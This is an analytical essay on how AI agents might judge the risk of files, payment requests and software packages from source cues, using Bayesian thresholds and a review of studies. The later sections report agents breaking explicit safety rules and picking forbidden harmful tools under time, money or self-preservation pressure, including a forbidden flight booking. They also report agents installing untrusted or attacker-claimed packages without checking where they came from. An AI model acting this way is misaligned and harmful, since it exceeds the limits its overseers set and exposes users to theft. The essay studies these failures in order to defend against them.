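An unfamiliar sender is a cue like any other, and its strength depends on how many harmless files also come from strangers. If strangers send 90% of harmful files and 30% of harmless ones, the ratio is 3, and the probability that a stranger's file is harmful rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. In a company that wins new customers every week, strangers might send 60% of the harmless files, which would lower the ratio to 1.5. The ratio would have to be about 1,000 for a stranger's file to be as likely harmful as not.

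Language models sometimes treat an unnamed source as if it were misleading. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models estimated how likely a statement was and then received a new sentence that should raise or lower that estimate. Jhang introduced the sentence either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, estimates moved 2 to 9 percentage points less with the second wording. Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, and Jhang doesn't say how large it should be. But in seven of the set-ups, the second wording also made estimates move the wrong way more often, which would make sense only if anonymous speakers were wrong more often than chance.

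Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found the reverse in small open models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a source of stated accuracy. If the source is right 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, each wrong option gets 10% of its hints, so a hint multiplies the odds of the suggested answer against any other by 7. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should change nothing. The small Qwen and Gemma models still moved substantially towards the hint from such a source, and they also did so when the prompt said that the source was never right.

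### When attackers copy the harmless pattern

A likelihood ratio reflects how attackers behaved at the time it was measured. Once they learn that agents look for a mismatch, they can send their files through channels that match. If the share of harmful files with the mismatch falls from 40% to 4%, while honest senders behave as before, the ratio falls from 20 to 2. A file with the mismatch then has about a 0.2% chance of being harmful.

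An agent that keeps using the old ratio overestimates the danger of mismatched files by a factor of ten, which causes needless refusals. It also underestimates the danger of matching files, putting it at 0.06% when the true figure is now almost 0.1%. This second mistake is harder to notice, and matching files now account for 96 of every 100 harmful files.

The ratio can fall below 1. If attackers take more care than honest senders, so that only 1% of harmful files show the mismatch, then a mismatch is slight evidence that a file is safe. This could happen with the email checks that many honest domains fail.

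How long a cue stays useful depends mostly on how hard it is to fake. An attacker can change a display name in seconds, so a ratio measured last year may be useless today. Getting a finance clerk to confirm a false account number over a known phone line is much harder, and the attacker has to do it again for each victim. An agent should store the date of each measurement with the ratio, and give less weight to old ratios for cues that are easy to fake.

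### Sources that are only partly reliable

A source may also make claims, such as "this file is clean" or "we have changed banks". How much a claim should change the agent's beliefs depends on how reliable the source is, which the agent doesn't know exactly either. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann built a model in which the agent uses the source's report to revise its estimates of both the claim's truth and the source's reliability. The model assumes that a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random. In their early paper *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Bovens and Hartmann note that a report from a source known to answer at random should leave the agent's confidence in the claim unchanged.

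Let *h* be the probability that the claim is true before anyone makes it, *t* the agent's trust that the source is reliable, and *a* the chance that an unreliable source would make this claim anyway. After the source makes the claim, Bayes' rule gives:

new belief in the claim = *h* × (*t* + *a*(1 − *t*)) ÷ (*ht* + *a*(1 − *t*))

new trust in the source = *ht* ÷ (*ht* + *a*(1 − *t*))

Suppose the importer's agent has 90% trust in the freight clerk's address and thinks there was a 5% chance that the firm would change banks this year. With *a* at 50%, the clerk's email raises the agent's belief in the change from 5% to 50%, but lowers its trust in the address from 90% to 47%, because one explanation for a surprising message is an unreliable source. Trust falls whenever *a*, the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim, is larger than *h*, the prior chance that the claim is true.

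A thief would announce a new bank account every time, so a coin toss is a poor description of one. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) allows for this by setting the source's own explanation of how a message arose against an alternative explanation. The agent weights the two by its trust in the source, which it revises after each message. If the alternative is a thief, *a* is 100%, and the same email leaves belief in the bank change at about 34% and trust in the address at 31%. So six years of honest invoices are poor support for this particular message, apart from the question of authority.

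People seem to reason partly in this way. Hahn, Harris and other psychologists had found that people weigh a message's content together with its source. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether the content also changes trust in the source. Participants rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading its claim. Ratings rose by about 0.5 after an expected claim, such as that drinking plenty of fluids helps a severe cough, and fell by about 1.1 after an unexpected one, such as that Valium helps. In a repeat with different participants, ratings rose again after expected claims, but the fall after unexpected ones was too small to be sure of.

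Collins and colleagues also found that people believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable source. That fits a rival model by Olsson and Angere, in which a source can be worse than random, so its claims are evidence for the opposite. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch later found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model, including when sources shared a background. The difference matters to an agent because a message from a source that answers at random should not change its beliefs, while one from a systematic liar is useful evidence. Few real sources lie that consistently, so an agent would need good evidence before taking a claim as a sign that the opposite is true.

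Reliability also includes both knowledge and honesty, which Harris and colleagues modelled separately for experts in a 2016 study. The freight clerk may be honest in saying that the converter is safe but have no way of knowing that it's infected.

If an agent judges a source by whether its claims sound plausible, a wrong starting belief will lead the agent to mark down an honest source for telling the truth. The agent may also never catch a consistent liar it trusted at the start, because each lie agrees with the ones before. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) contrasts this approach with one based on outcomes, where the agent compares what a source said with what turned out to be true. Outcomes are better evidence when they are available. The importer has some, since its finance staff phone suppliers about account changes and could record which emails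 proved genuine.

A model given a source's track record may not use it. Zhang and colleagues described two sources that disagreed, one right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, and then swapped the records. With everything else equal, Bayes' rule favours the better source by 7 to 1, so the swap should change which source the model chooses. GPT-6 Sol switched every time. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time when asked, but the swap had no effect on its choices. In two related Qwen models, restating the facts and adding an explicit rule for weighing them raised the effect of a swap from under 5 percentage points to about 65.

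Real sources seldom come with a numerical score. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models, up to GPT-5, with figures attributed to real news sites. The models barely distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, but that effect was also small. Asking a model to rate the site before answering helped somewhat.

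### When inspection makes origin irrelevant

Once the agent knows for certain whether an item is harmful, it no longer needs the item's origin to judge the danger. Suppose the importer has already vetted a copy of the port's official converter and stored its hash. If the stranger's file has the same hash, it's the same program, and it doesn't matter who sent it. This check takes about a second, so even the customs agent has time for it. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the disputed fact in their scenarios, nearly all the models that had weighed the sources differently gave the right answer at least 96% of the time.

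Most inspections are less conclusive. A scanner might catch 90% of harmful files and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 10/99, or about 0.1. It would lower the risk of a mismatched file from 2% to 0.2%, and that of a matching file from 0.06% to 0.006%. After the same clean scan, the mismatched file would still be over 30 times as likely to be harmful as the matching one, and twice as likely as an average unscanned file.

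That calculation assumes the scanner works equally well on files from every source. But a careful attacker tests a file against common scanners before sending it, so a clean result may be weaker evidence of safety when the source is suspicious, which is when the agent most wants to rely on it.

Inspection also covers only what the inspector saw, which may not include anything the agent later installs on the item's instructions. A program that updates itself may be safe when inspected and harmful a few days later, so the agent still needs to know who controls the updates. The agent also needs to know who produced the inspection result. If the harness ran the scan, the agent can rely fully on the result, but a note in a text file beside the converter that it passed a scan is only an unverified claim.

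## Choosing before a full check is possible

Whether the agent should run a file with a 2% chance of being harmful depends on how much the importer would gain from a good file and lose from a bad one.

### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a file is harmful, *B* the benefit of using a harmless file and *L* the loss from using a harmful one. Leaving the file alone counts as zero for now. On average, using the file is worth:

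(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

This is positive when (1 − *p*) × *B* is larger than *p* × *L*. Rearranging gives the rule that the agent should act only if:

*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

Suppose the benefit is 10 and the loss is 1,000, in the same units. The threshold is 10 ÷ 1,010, or just under 1%. The file from the earlier example, whose sender didn't match the publisher's declared channel, had a 2% chance of being harmful (1.96% before rounding), which is above the threshold, so the agent shouldn't run it. Running it at once would bring an average gain of 9.8 and an average loss of 19.6, for a net result of about −9.8.

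The loss is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and the threshold is very sensitive to it. If the loss were 500, the threshold would be almost exactly 2%, and the agent's two options would be about equally good. The stranger's file in the last section had about a 0.3% chance of being harmful, so with a loss of 1,000 the agent should run it. Anyone who finds that reckless probably thinks the importer would lose far more than 100 times the file's value if passwords were stolen. At a loss of 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the agent should leave the file alone.

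Averages can also be a poor guide when a single loss would close the company. Under the formula, a one in 1,000 chance of losing a million counts the same as a certain loss of 1,000. A small importer could survive losing 1,000 but not a million, so it may reasonably set a lower threshold for losses of that size. A developer whose agent works for thousands of companies has a similar reason for caution, because every copy may make the same mistake on the same day.

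### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent runs a quick scan, at a loss of 2, mostly from delay, and uses the file only if the result is clean. The scan catches 90% of harmful files and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

Out of 10,000 files with the mismatch, about 9,804 are harmless and 196 are harmful. The scan clears 9,314 of the harmless files, which adds about 93,100. It misses about 20 of the harmful ones, which subtracts 19,600, and scanning subtracts another 20,000. The total is about 53,500, or roughly 5.4 per file, compared with −9.8 per file for running every file unscanned.

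| Chance that the file is harmful | Use it at once | Scan, then use it if clean | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 2% | −9.8 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 10% | −91 | −3.5 | 0 |

With these figures, the scan is the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 0.3% and 7%. At 0.1%, the scan would add only 0.4 to the value of the choice, less than the 2 lost by running it. At 10%, a file that passed the scan would still have a 1.2% chance of being harmful, which is above the threshold.

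A check has no value if its result can't change the decision. At a risk of 0.05%, a flagged file would have only about a 0.9% chance of being harmful, so the agent should use it anyway and had no need to scan it. In the 2% case, a flag raises the chance to about 26%. The agent should then refuse every flagged file even though nearly three in four are harmless, so a good decision rule may produce many false alarms.

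The check also has to finish in time. The customs agent's ten-minute scan doesn't help if the agent has only a minute left to decide, however accurate the scan is.

### When refusing has a cost

Leaving the file alone isn't always free. Suppose the cargo would miss its slot and the importer would pay 15 for storage. If no check is possible, the agent has to choose between −9.8 and −15, so it should run the file with the 2% risk. Both choices lose money on average, but running the file loses less. If *C* is the cost of refusing, the threshold becomes:

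*p* < (*B* + *C*) ÷ (*B* + *L*)

Here that is 25 ÷ 1,010, or about 2.5%. The 10 and the 15 have to be separate amounts. If the benefit of 10 is avoiding the storage bill, adding the bill as a cost of refusing would count it twice and make the agent too willing to take the risk.

If there were time, the scan would still be the better choice, worth about 4.4 even after subtracting the storage bill each time it flags a file. The agent should also compare running the file with its best alternative, which may be better than refusing. When the freight firm's converter is in the same folder, the storage bill is no reason to run the stranger's converter.

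### Real and claimed deadlines

The harm from refusing depends on whether the deadline is real. Fraudsters often invent one, because a victim who has time to phone the real supplier may discover the fraud. Urgent wording in a message is therefore another cue with its own likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 60% of harmful files and 10% of harmless ones come with a demand to hurry. (These figures are invented, and an importer should count its own messages.) Such a demand is then six times as common with harmful files, so it raises the risk of the mismatched file from 2% to about 11% if the mismatch and the demand are independent cues. At 11% the scan is no longer worth running, and the agent should leave the file alone. The increase should be smaller if the cues overlap, as when an honest clerk rushing to catch a train writes from a private account and asks for a quick reply.

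The port's closing time is different, because the sender of the converter had no part in setting it. To tell a real limit from a claimed one, the agent can ask whether the limit would exist if the message had never arrived. It can then look for confirmation somewhere the sender doesn't control, such as the port's published hours or the contract in the importer's own files. It should also find out what happens if the deadline passes. Paying an invoice a day late may cost a little interest, which is a poor reason to skip a phone call about a new bank account. A sender who wants the money today and can't be reached by phone has ruled out the most important check.

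A real deadline isn't evidence that the item is safe. A thief who knows the port's hours can send a malicious converter late on Friday, when the agent has the least time to examine it.

A confirmed deadline increases the loss from refusing but normally doesn't change the probability of harm. A deadline that only the sender has mentioned raises the probability of harm, and the agent should discount the loss from missing it. If there is a 20% chance that the deadline is real, the 15 for storage counts as 3. The threshold is then about 1.3%, so the file fails even at its original 2% probability of harm.

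### Options between yes and no

So far the agent could only run the file, scan it or leave it alone. It often has better options, and several of them reduce the possible loss, so the agent doesn't need a more accurate estimate of the probability of harm.

An isolated environment is the obvious safeguard for the converter. The program needs only the cargo list, so the harness could run it without passwords or a network connection and then retrieve the finished list. Suppose setting this up reduces the payoff by 2 and isolation cuts the possible loss from 1,000 to 100, with the remaining 100 reflecting the chance that malicious code might still alter the list. Using the mismatched file would then be worth about 5.8, slightly more than scanning it. Malware that stays inactive during a test can fool a scanner, but isolation doesn't depend on detecting it. The agent only needs to stop the program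 from reaching anything valuable. The environment has to be prepared in advance, because an agent with one minute left can't build one from scratch.

Reversible steps reduce the loss in a similar way. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI asks models to prefer actions that are easy to undo, especially those the model can undo without the user's help. Before an irreversible action, the model should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant offers to archive them instead. Preferring reversible steps works well for files and settings but not for leaked secrets.

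The agent may also reach the same goal by a safer route. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a tax credit and gives an income and a social security number. A web page offers instant verification through a URL that would contain both. The assistant should keep looking and answer from official sources, which helps the user just as much without sending the number anywhere. OpenAI also wants models to judge the recipient separately from the tool, because a reputable browser can deliver data to a disreputable site. For the importer, a safer route might be typing the cargo list into the port's own web form, if there is time.

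When a full check isn't possible, a quick partial one, such as comparing a hash or verifying a signature, may be enough. These checks test only narrow properties, so the agent should use the result to revise its estimate of the danger and then apply the threshold.

Asking the user is often the best option, but it takes someone's time. OpenAI warns that if an agent asks about every trivial step, people may start approving everything without reading it. It suggests agreeing limits in advance, such as which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop, and storing them in a record that software can check. The importer's manager could decide on Monday that converters run only in isolation, and that the agent may accept a weekend's storage charge if isolation fails. The agent can then act on Friday even if the manager is unavailable.

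### A short procedure

An agent with a minute left may not have time to work out the value of every option. It can go through these questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Does this source have authority over the decision? If not, use a source that does, or ask someone who may decide.
2. Is there confirmation of the deadline from anyone except the sender? If not, make the full check and let the claimed deadline pass.
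3. Can a check that finishes in time settle whether the item is harmful? If so, follow its result.
4. Can isolation, a reversible step or another route give most of the benefit with much less to lose? If so, take it.
5. Is the estimated probability of harm below the threshold, counting only confirmed costs of refusing? If so, act and tell the user about the risk. If not, refuse and tell the user what was left undone.

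For the email announcing the freight firm's new bank account, the agent stops at the first question, because it may rely only on the supplier register to decide where the money goes. It has to go further through the questions for the converter. The port's system shows the closing time, so the deadline is real. If neither file matches a stored hash, the agent runs the freight firm's converter in a sealed environment, provided the harness has one ready. Otherwise it goes on to the last question, which the firm's file easily passes because its risk is about 0.1%.

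This resembles what Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists call a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, where at least one answer to each question settles the decision. A well-known example helps hospital doctors decide which patients with chest pain need a coronary care bed. If the patient's heart trace shows a particular change, doctors assign the bed without asking the remaining questions. These trees leave out a lot of information, yet they often predict new cases about as well as statistical models that use all of it.

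Designers of a fast-and-frugal tree normally choose and order the questions by how well each cue predicts the outcome. The list above instead starts with authority, which may have nothing to do with whether the item is harmful. Its last question also requires a calculation, which a true tree would avoid. A company could replace the calculation with rules worked out in advance, such as "never run a file with a channel mismatch outside isolation".

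The order of a tree's exits also affects which mistakes it makes. If the early questions can end only in refusal, the tree will reject many harmless items, and if they can end only in approval, it will let more harmful ones through. An attacker who learns of an early exit to approval needs to fake only that one cue. The hash match in the third question is a reasonable place for such an exit because it is so hard to fake, while a familiar sender's name would be a terrible place because it is easy to fake.

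An agent that asks fixed questions is harder to persuade than one that makes a fresh judgement each time. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations that their writers didn't foresee. But it thinks clear rules make most sense when errors would be very harmful, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the agent. Payments to a new bank account meet all three conditions. Choosing a file converter meets them less clearly, so the agent can rely more on an estimate.

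### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 states something close to the threshold rule. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, would use its help to hurt others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the users have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small. This advice is about people's requests, but the same reasoning applies to files and payments.

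Claude should be more skeptical of claims about who sent a message than of output from an established tool. Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message includes text that is supposedly from the business that deployed Claude, and nothing confirms this, Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary if the text is a request to be more careful.

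That exception makes sense given the threshold. If the importer's agent acts on an unverified note that turns out to be false, holding a payment until Monday may cost a late fee, while paying a new account may cost the whole payment. But requests for caution aren't always harmless, since a competitor could send a hold request every week until the freight firm stopped serving the importer.

OpenAI relies more on labels. Under the 2025 rules, the application labels each message as coming from OpenAI, the developer, the user or a tool, and the model can't change the label. Text from a web page is still a tool's output, even if it is presented as a message from the system administrator. OpenAI also tells models not to let such text change how they interpret their higher-level rules, even if it includes a warning that thousands of people will die. This is a sensible defence against invented emergencies,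 although a true warning may be a good reason to contact the user.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the edition of 29 October 2026, which aims to help models use good judgement where their instructions don't address the situation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German summary of that edition, describes a new section on context, which includes files, tool results and memories of earlier conversations. The model should weigh how useful a piece of context is against the risk that it is outdated or that the model has misunderstood it. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

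In one of the new examples, which is almost the same as the importer's case, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. It doesn't need to estimate how likely fraud is, because a change of account is enough reason to ask.

Under the 2026 edition, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz notes another addition, that a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or acting indirectly. The customs agent, for example, shouldn't ask a second agent to run a converter that it may not run itself.

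These documents describe what the companies want, but their models don't always comply. According to KIberblick, OpenAI acknowledges in the new edition that the models in its products don't yet fully follow it.

### What happens to models under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models keep to their safety rules when doing so would mean failing at a task. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy or spread themselves. In each one, an agent has a safe tool and a harmful tool, either of which would complete the task. The instructions warn the agent against the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Every valid call to the safe tool returns an error, and the researchers increase the pressure to see whether the agent switches to the harmful tool.

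Sehwag and colleagues used six kinds of pressure, including time, money, scarce resources and threats to the model's own survival. Combining each scenario with each kind of pressure gave 5,874 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score for choosing the harmful tool, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. All the models chose it significantly more often under high pressure than under none. Every kind of pressure had some effect, but model families differed in which kinds affected them most.

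The harmful tool's name also mattered. In one scenario, the researchers took a tool that forced its way to higher access rights and gave it a name suggesting that it only turned on direct access to a log. With harmless-sounding names like this, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tools' functions and the warnings explicitly describing their harm stayed the same.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, took tasks from three existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and added a medical scenario. They gave the agents strict rules, then set goals that conflicted with them. If a task could not be completed without breaking a rule, a well-explained refusal counted as success. On the other tasks, an agent that reached the goal by breaking a rule still got credit for reaching it.

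| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals met, low pressure | Goals met, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 32% | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o also met more of its goals, which suggests it was trading safety for success. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both measures, and Llama-3-70B met only slightly more of its goals, so this trade is less general than Jiang and Tang present it. The three weaker models broke more than half the rules even under low pressure, so pressure explains only part of their failures.

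Telling the agents to review their own plans didn't help. GPT-4o followed slightly fewer rules with the review than without it. Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning helps a model justify breaking rules, and they report that GPT-4o produced the most elaborate justifications. But GPT-4o also scored those justifications, and a difference of under two percentage points is weak evidence for the claim.

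They also tried keeping urgent messages and reports of failed attempts away from the part of the agent that makes plans. Under high pressure, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance by nine percentage points, but GPT-4o's by less than two. The importer could similarly have one model estimate a file's danger without being given the deadline. A program would then take the deadline into account only when comparing that estimate with the threshold. The deadline would still count against refusing, but it couldn't lower the model's estimate. Any urgent wording from the sender would need to be entered separately, as a cue with its own likelihood ratio.

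Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of time pressure. Sehwag and colleagues separate it from the other five kinds of pressure, but in their time-pressure scenarios the safe tool also never works. The agent may choose the harmful tool because it is the only one left, so a longer deadline might make little difference. Jiang and Tang mix deadlines with blocked options and insistent users, so we can't tell how much of the decline in their table comes from time pressure. In a preliminary test, they also found that longer tasks and unreliable tools reduced compliance even without urgent messages.

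Jiang and Tang come closest to isolating the effect of urgency in a single example. An agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning under a rule against flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent decides to book a flight as an exception when the task includes urgent wording, but explains that no permitted route exists when that wording is absent and the trains are the same. The comparison is good, but they don't report how often each result occurred.

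In both experiments the agents also knew which actions were forbidden, so the experiments tested whether a model obeys a limit under pressure. The customs agent instead has to estimate a danger it can't see. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A cleaner test would give the agent a safe check that works but takes ten minutes, and vary only whether the agent has one minute or an hour.

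## Whether agents check origin when they choose and install software

The customs agent can be excused for not checking where its converter came from, because it has only a minute. Coding agents often have no such deadline when they install software, so researchers can test whether they check origin when they have time. The agents mostly don't, although they are good at noticing misspelled package names.

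### Unread signatures and attestations

To find out whether coding assistants look at provenance signals, Shan drew six research projects at random from a list of 87, after screening out unsuitable ones. Three were for supercomputing and three for quantum computing. Shan then made nine versions of each:

- the original, with nothing added
- four versions with one valid signal each, which was a list of components, a signed release, an attestation or a file naming the project's official channels
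- two versions with a signature or an attestation from an identity that the project hadn't declared
- one version with all four valid signals
- one version whose own descriptive files contradicted each other, for example about who wrote the software

Three models tried to install every version: Claude Sonnet 5, the low-priced Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small open model that Shan ran on a personal computer. Each model worked in two harnesses, one that asked for approval before every command and one that ran commands straight away. Shan fixed the plan before the first of the 1,920 trials and scored them from the computer's logs, not from the assistants' own accounts.

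Assistants opened a signal before deciding whether to install in 9 of the 1,920 trials, or 0.5%. In three of those nine, the assistant never installed anything. No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or attestation, so none reached the step that would have revealed a wrong identity.

Of the 1,344 trials with at least one added signal, 8 included an opening, compared with none of the 384 trials on original versions. The ninth opening was in a version with contradictory files. By Shan's test, a gap this large would appear about half the time even if the signals had no effect. The comparison is also weakened by the original versions' lack of the added files, which left assistants less to open. The rate of 8 in 1,344 is more informative because it shows how rarely assistants looked when signals were present.

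All nine openings came from Claude Sonnet 5, on two of the six projects. The versions with a valid attestation had the most, at 4 of 192 trials, and the versions with all four signals had none. With so few openings, we can't tell whether some signals attract more attention than others.

The approval step didn't help. Assistants opened a signal in 3 of 960 trials with it and 6 of 960 without it. But a script automatically granted all 4,498 requests, so the experiment tested only whether having to ask makes an assistant more careful. A person who read the requests and sometimes refused might have had more effect.

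Shan also ran a smaller set of trials on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K2.6, using only the original versions and those with all four signals. Kimi opened a signal in one of its 72 trials, and the other two models never did. None of the three verified anything. Fable cost about a dollar per trial, ten times as much as Sonnet, and used up the budget after 50 trials. With so few trials, Fable's true rate of opening signals could be as high as 7%.

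The set-up may have discouraged checking in several ways. The assistants had no network connection, so they couldn't download a verification tool or consult a public log. They installed from a local copy that the user had supplied, which gave them less reason to ask where it came from than if they had fetched a package by name. Nothing in the task suggested a problem. Most of their installations also failed, because they couldn't download the other packages the software needed.

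Sonnet, the only model that repeatedly opened signals, finished normally in just 57% of its 360 trials. It produced unreadable output in 81 trials and ran out of turns in another 75. The small Qwen model typically finished in two turns, which is hardly enough to look around the project.

These limits could explain why no assistant verified a signature, but they explain less well why Sonnet, which averaged about 20 turns per trial, so rarely opened a text file already in the folder.

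### Bad names and bad sources

An agent that ignores signatures might still notice when something looks wrong. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested this with everyday coding tools in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They wrote twelve scenarios in which a project's setup files would lead an agent to install something unsafe, and ran them on nine combinations of model and harness. The agents received an ordinary request to set up the project, with no mention of security. The danger counted as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing.

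The table adds up the runs across all nine combinations for eight kinds of problem:

| Problem | Runs caught | Combinations that caught at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | 9 |
| Plausible alternative spelling | 217 of 270 | 5 |
| Installation advice in an error message | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| Second registry that replaces a common package | 55 of 90 | 5 |
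| Untrusted registry at a public web address | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Untrusted registry named in a less visible place | 25 of 90 | 1 |
| Untrusted registry on the same computer | 17 of 90 | 1 |
| Version with a published security fault | 0 of 270 | 0 |

The agents were much better at spotting misspelled package names than bad sources. A model has seen the names of popular packages many times, so it can recognize a misspelling without looking it up. Bagmar and Saraf suggest, without having tested it, that training data includes many warnings about misspelled packages but few about extra registries, which companies routinely use for their own software.

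An agent that misses an untrusted registry isn't always reasoning badly. If many honest projects use an extra registry, its presence has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and an agent that refused all of them would raise many false alarms. Bagmar and Saraf accept that an agent could reasonably take a registry on the same computer for a developer's own copy. They also tested a few harmless projects, a range they call narrow, and every agent installed the right packages without a needless warning. A better test of false alarms would include many honest companies with private registries.

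The agents did pay attention to where installation advice appeared. When an error message recommended installing a package, every combination refused in every run, often because the package wasn't on the project's list of requirements. Yet most followed similar advice in the project's setup files. They seem to trust project files and distrust program output, which is a sensible starting point but leaves them exposed to anyone who can edit those files.

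The same model could do well in one harness and badly in another. When the untrusted registry was on the same computer, Claude Opus 4.8 caught it in all 10 runs in Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs with the identical project in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the registry was at a public address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and in all 10 in Copilot CLI.

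Bagmar and Saraf attribute Opus's success to the pause for approval in Claude Code, and Sonnet's to the security advice in Copilot CLI's built-in instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the two products differ in other ways, and they didn't switch either feature on and off separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same pause and missed the registry every time. Shan isolated an approval step and found no benefit, though openings were so rare in that study that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Whatever the cause, a model's good result in one harness is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

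Before Opus refused to install the package from the registry on the same computer, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected passwords and access keys. The registry may have made Opus suspicious, but it based its refusal on what it found in the package. An agent in a hurry may have to decide from the registry alone, and these results don't show how well Opus would do that.

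Many warnings came too late. Agents installed a package with a wrong name in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they pointed out the problem afterwards. A malicious package can run its code during installation, so it may have stolen passwords before the warning. A late warning is more useful for a version with a known fault, because the developer can replace that version before anyone uses the software. Opus named the fault after installing in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Agents in the other seven combinations of model and tool never mentioned it.

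An agent may not pass an installer's warning on to the user. The npm installer prints a notice when it installs a package with a known fault. In a separate experiment with 20 faulty packages, Opus passed this notice on all 20 times, while GPT-5.5 did so once.

Bagmar and Saraf didn't test people on the same projects, so their results don't show that agents are worse than developers. But they cite a study by Singla and colleagues that examined 117,062 changes to the packages that software projects rely on. Agents chose a version with a known fault in 2.46% of their changes, and people did so in 1.64% of theirs. The gap is fairly small, and it could partly reflect differences in the projects people give to agents.

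### Packages under names that nobody owned

In August 2026, news sites reported that coding agents had installed packages under names that nobody had registered until researchers claimed them. TechRadar published *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* on 30 August. Five days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the finding and quoted an interview in which Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, explained the work. Both accounts rely on the same researchers, at an Israeli startup that hadn't yet launched publicly, so they count as one piece of evidence.

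*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers scanned 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for llms.txt and llms-full.txt files, which websites publish for language models to read. On 120 of the sites, or about 2%, such a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. Anyone could have registered those names and put a program there.

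The researchers claimed a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one. A few dozen more machines followed, some at other Fortune 500 companies and some at startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

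An agent in this position has spelled the package name correctly and is following the real vendor's instructions. The file is good evidence of what the vendor once intended, but not of who controls the package name today. The abandoned GitHub accounts behind some agent skills had the same weakness. Two quick lookups could have exposed the problem, since the package was brand new and its publisher had no visible connection to the vendor.

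Hertz says agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them", and that the people supervising them don't either. The evidence shows that this happens in real companies, which neither Shan nor Bagmar and Saraf could show, but it doesn't show how often. The accounts don't give the number of agents that read the files and didn't install the packages, so a few dozen installations could be a large or a tiny share of the total.

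### Choosing among equivalent tools

Before an agent runs anything, it may have to choose among several tools that do the same job. If it chooses by the wording of their descriptions rather than by the provider's reputation, an attacker needs only a well-written description and doesn't have to earn or steal a good reputation.

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models ten groups of equivalent online services, such as weather forecasts, with five services in each group. They wrote 100 requests per group and repeated each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once. A model with no preferences would have sent each service 20% of the requests. Some models strongly favoured particular services, and others tended to pick services near the top of the list. On average, between 25% and 37% of a model's choices would have had to go to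 a different service to make the shares equal.

The best predictor of a service's popularity was how closely its description matched the request. Scrambling the descriptions also changed the models' choices more than scrambling the names did. But together, all the features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured explained less than 40% of the variation in the models' preferences. Most of the models favoured the same services, so a description written to attract one model may attract several.

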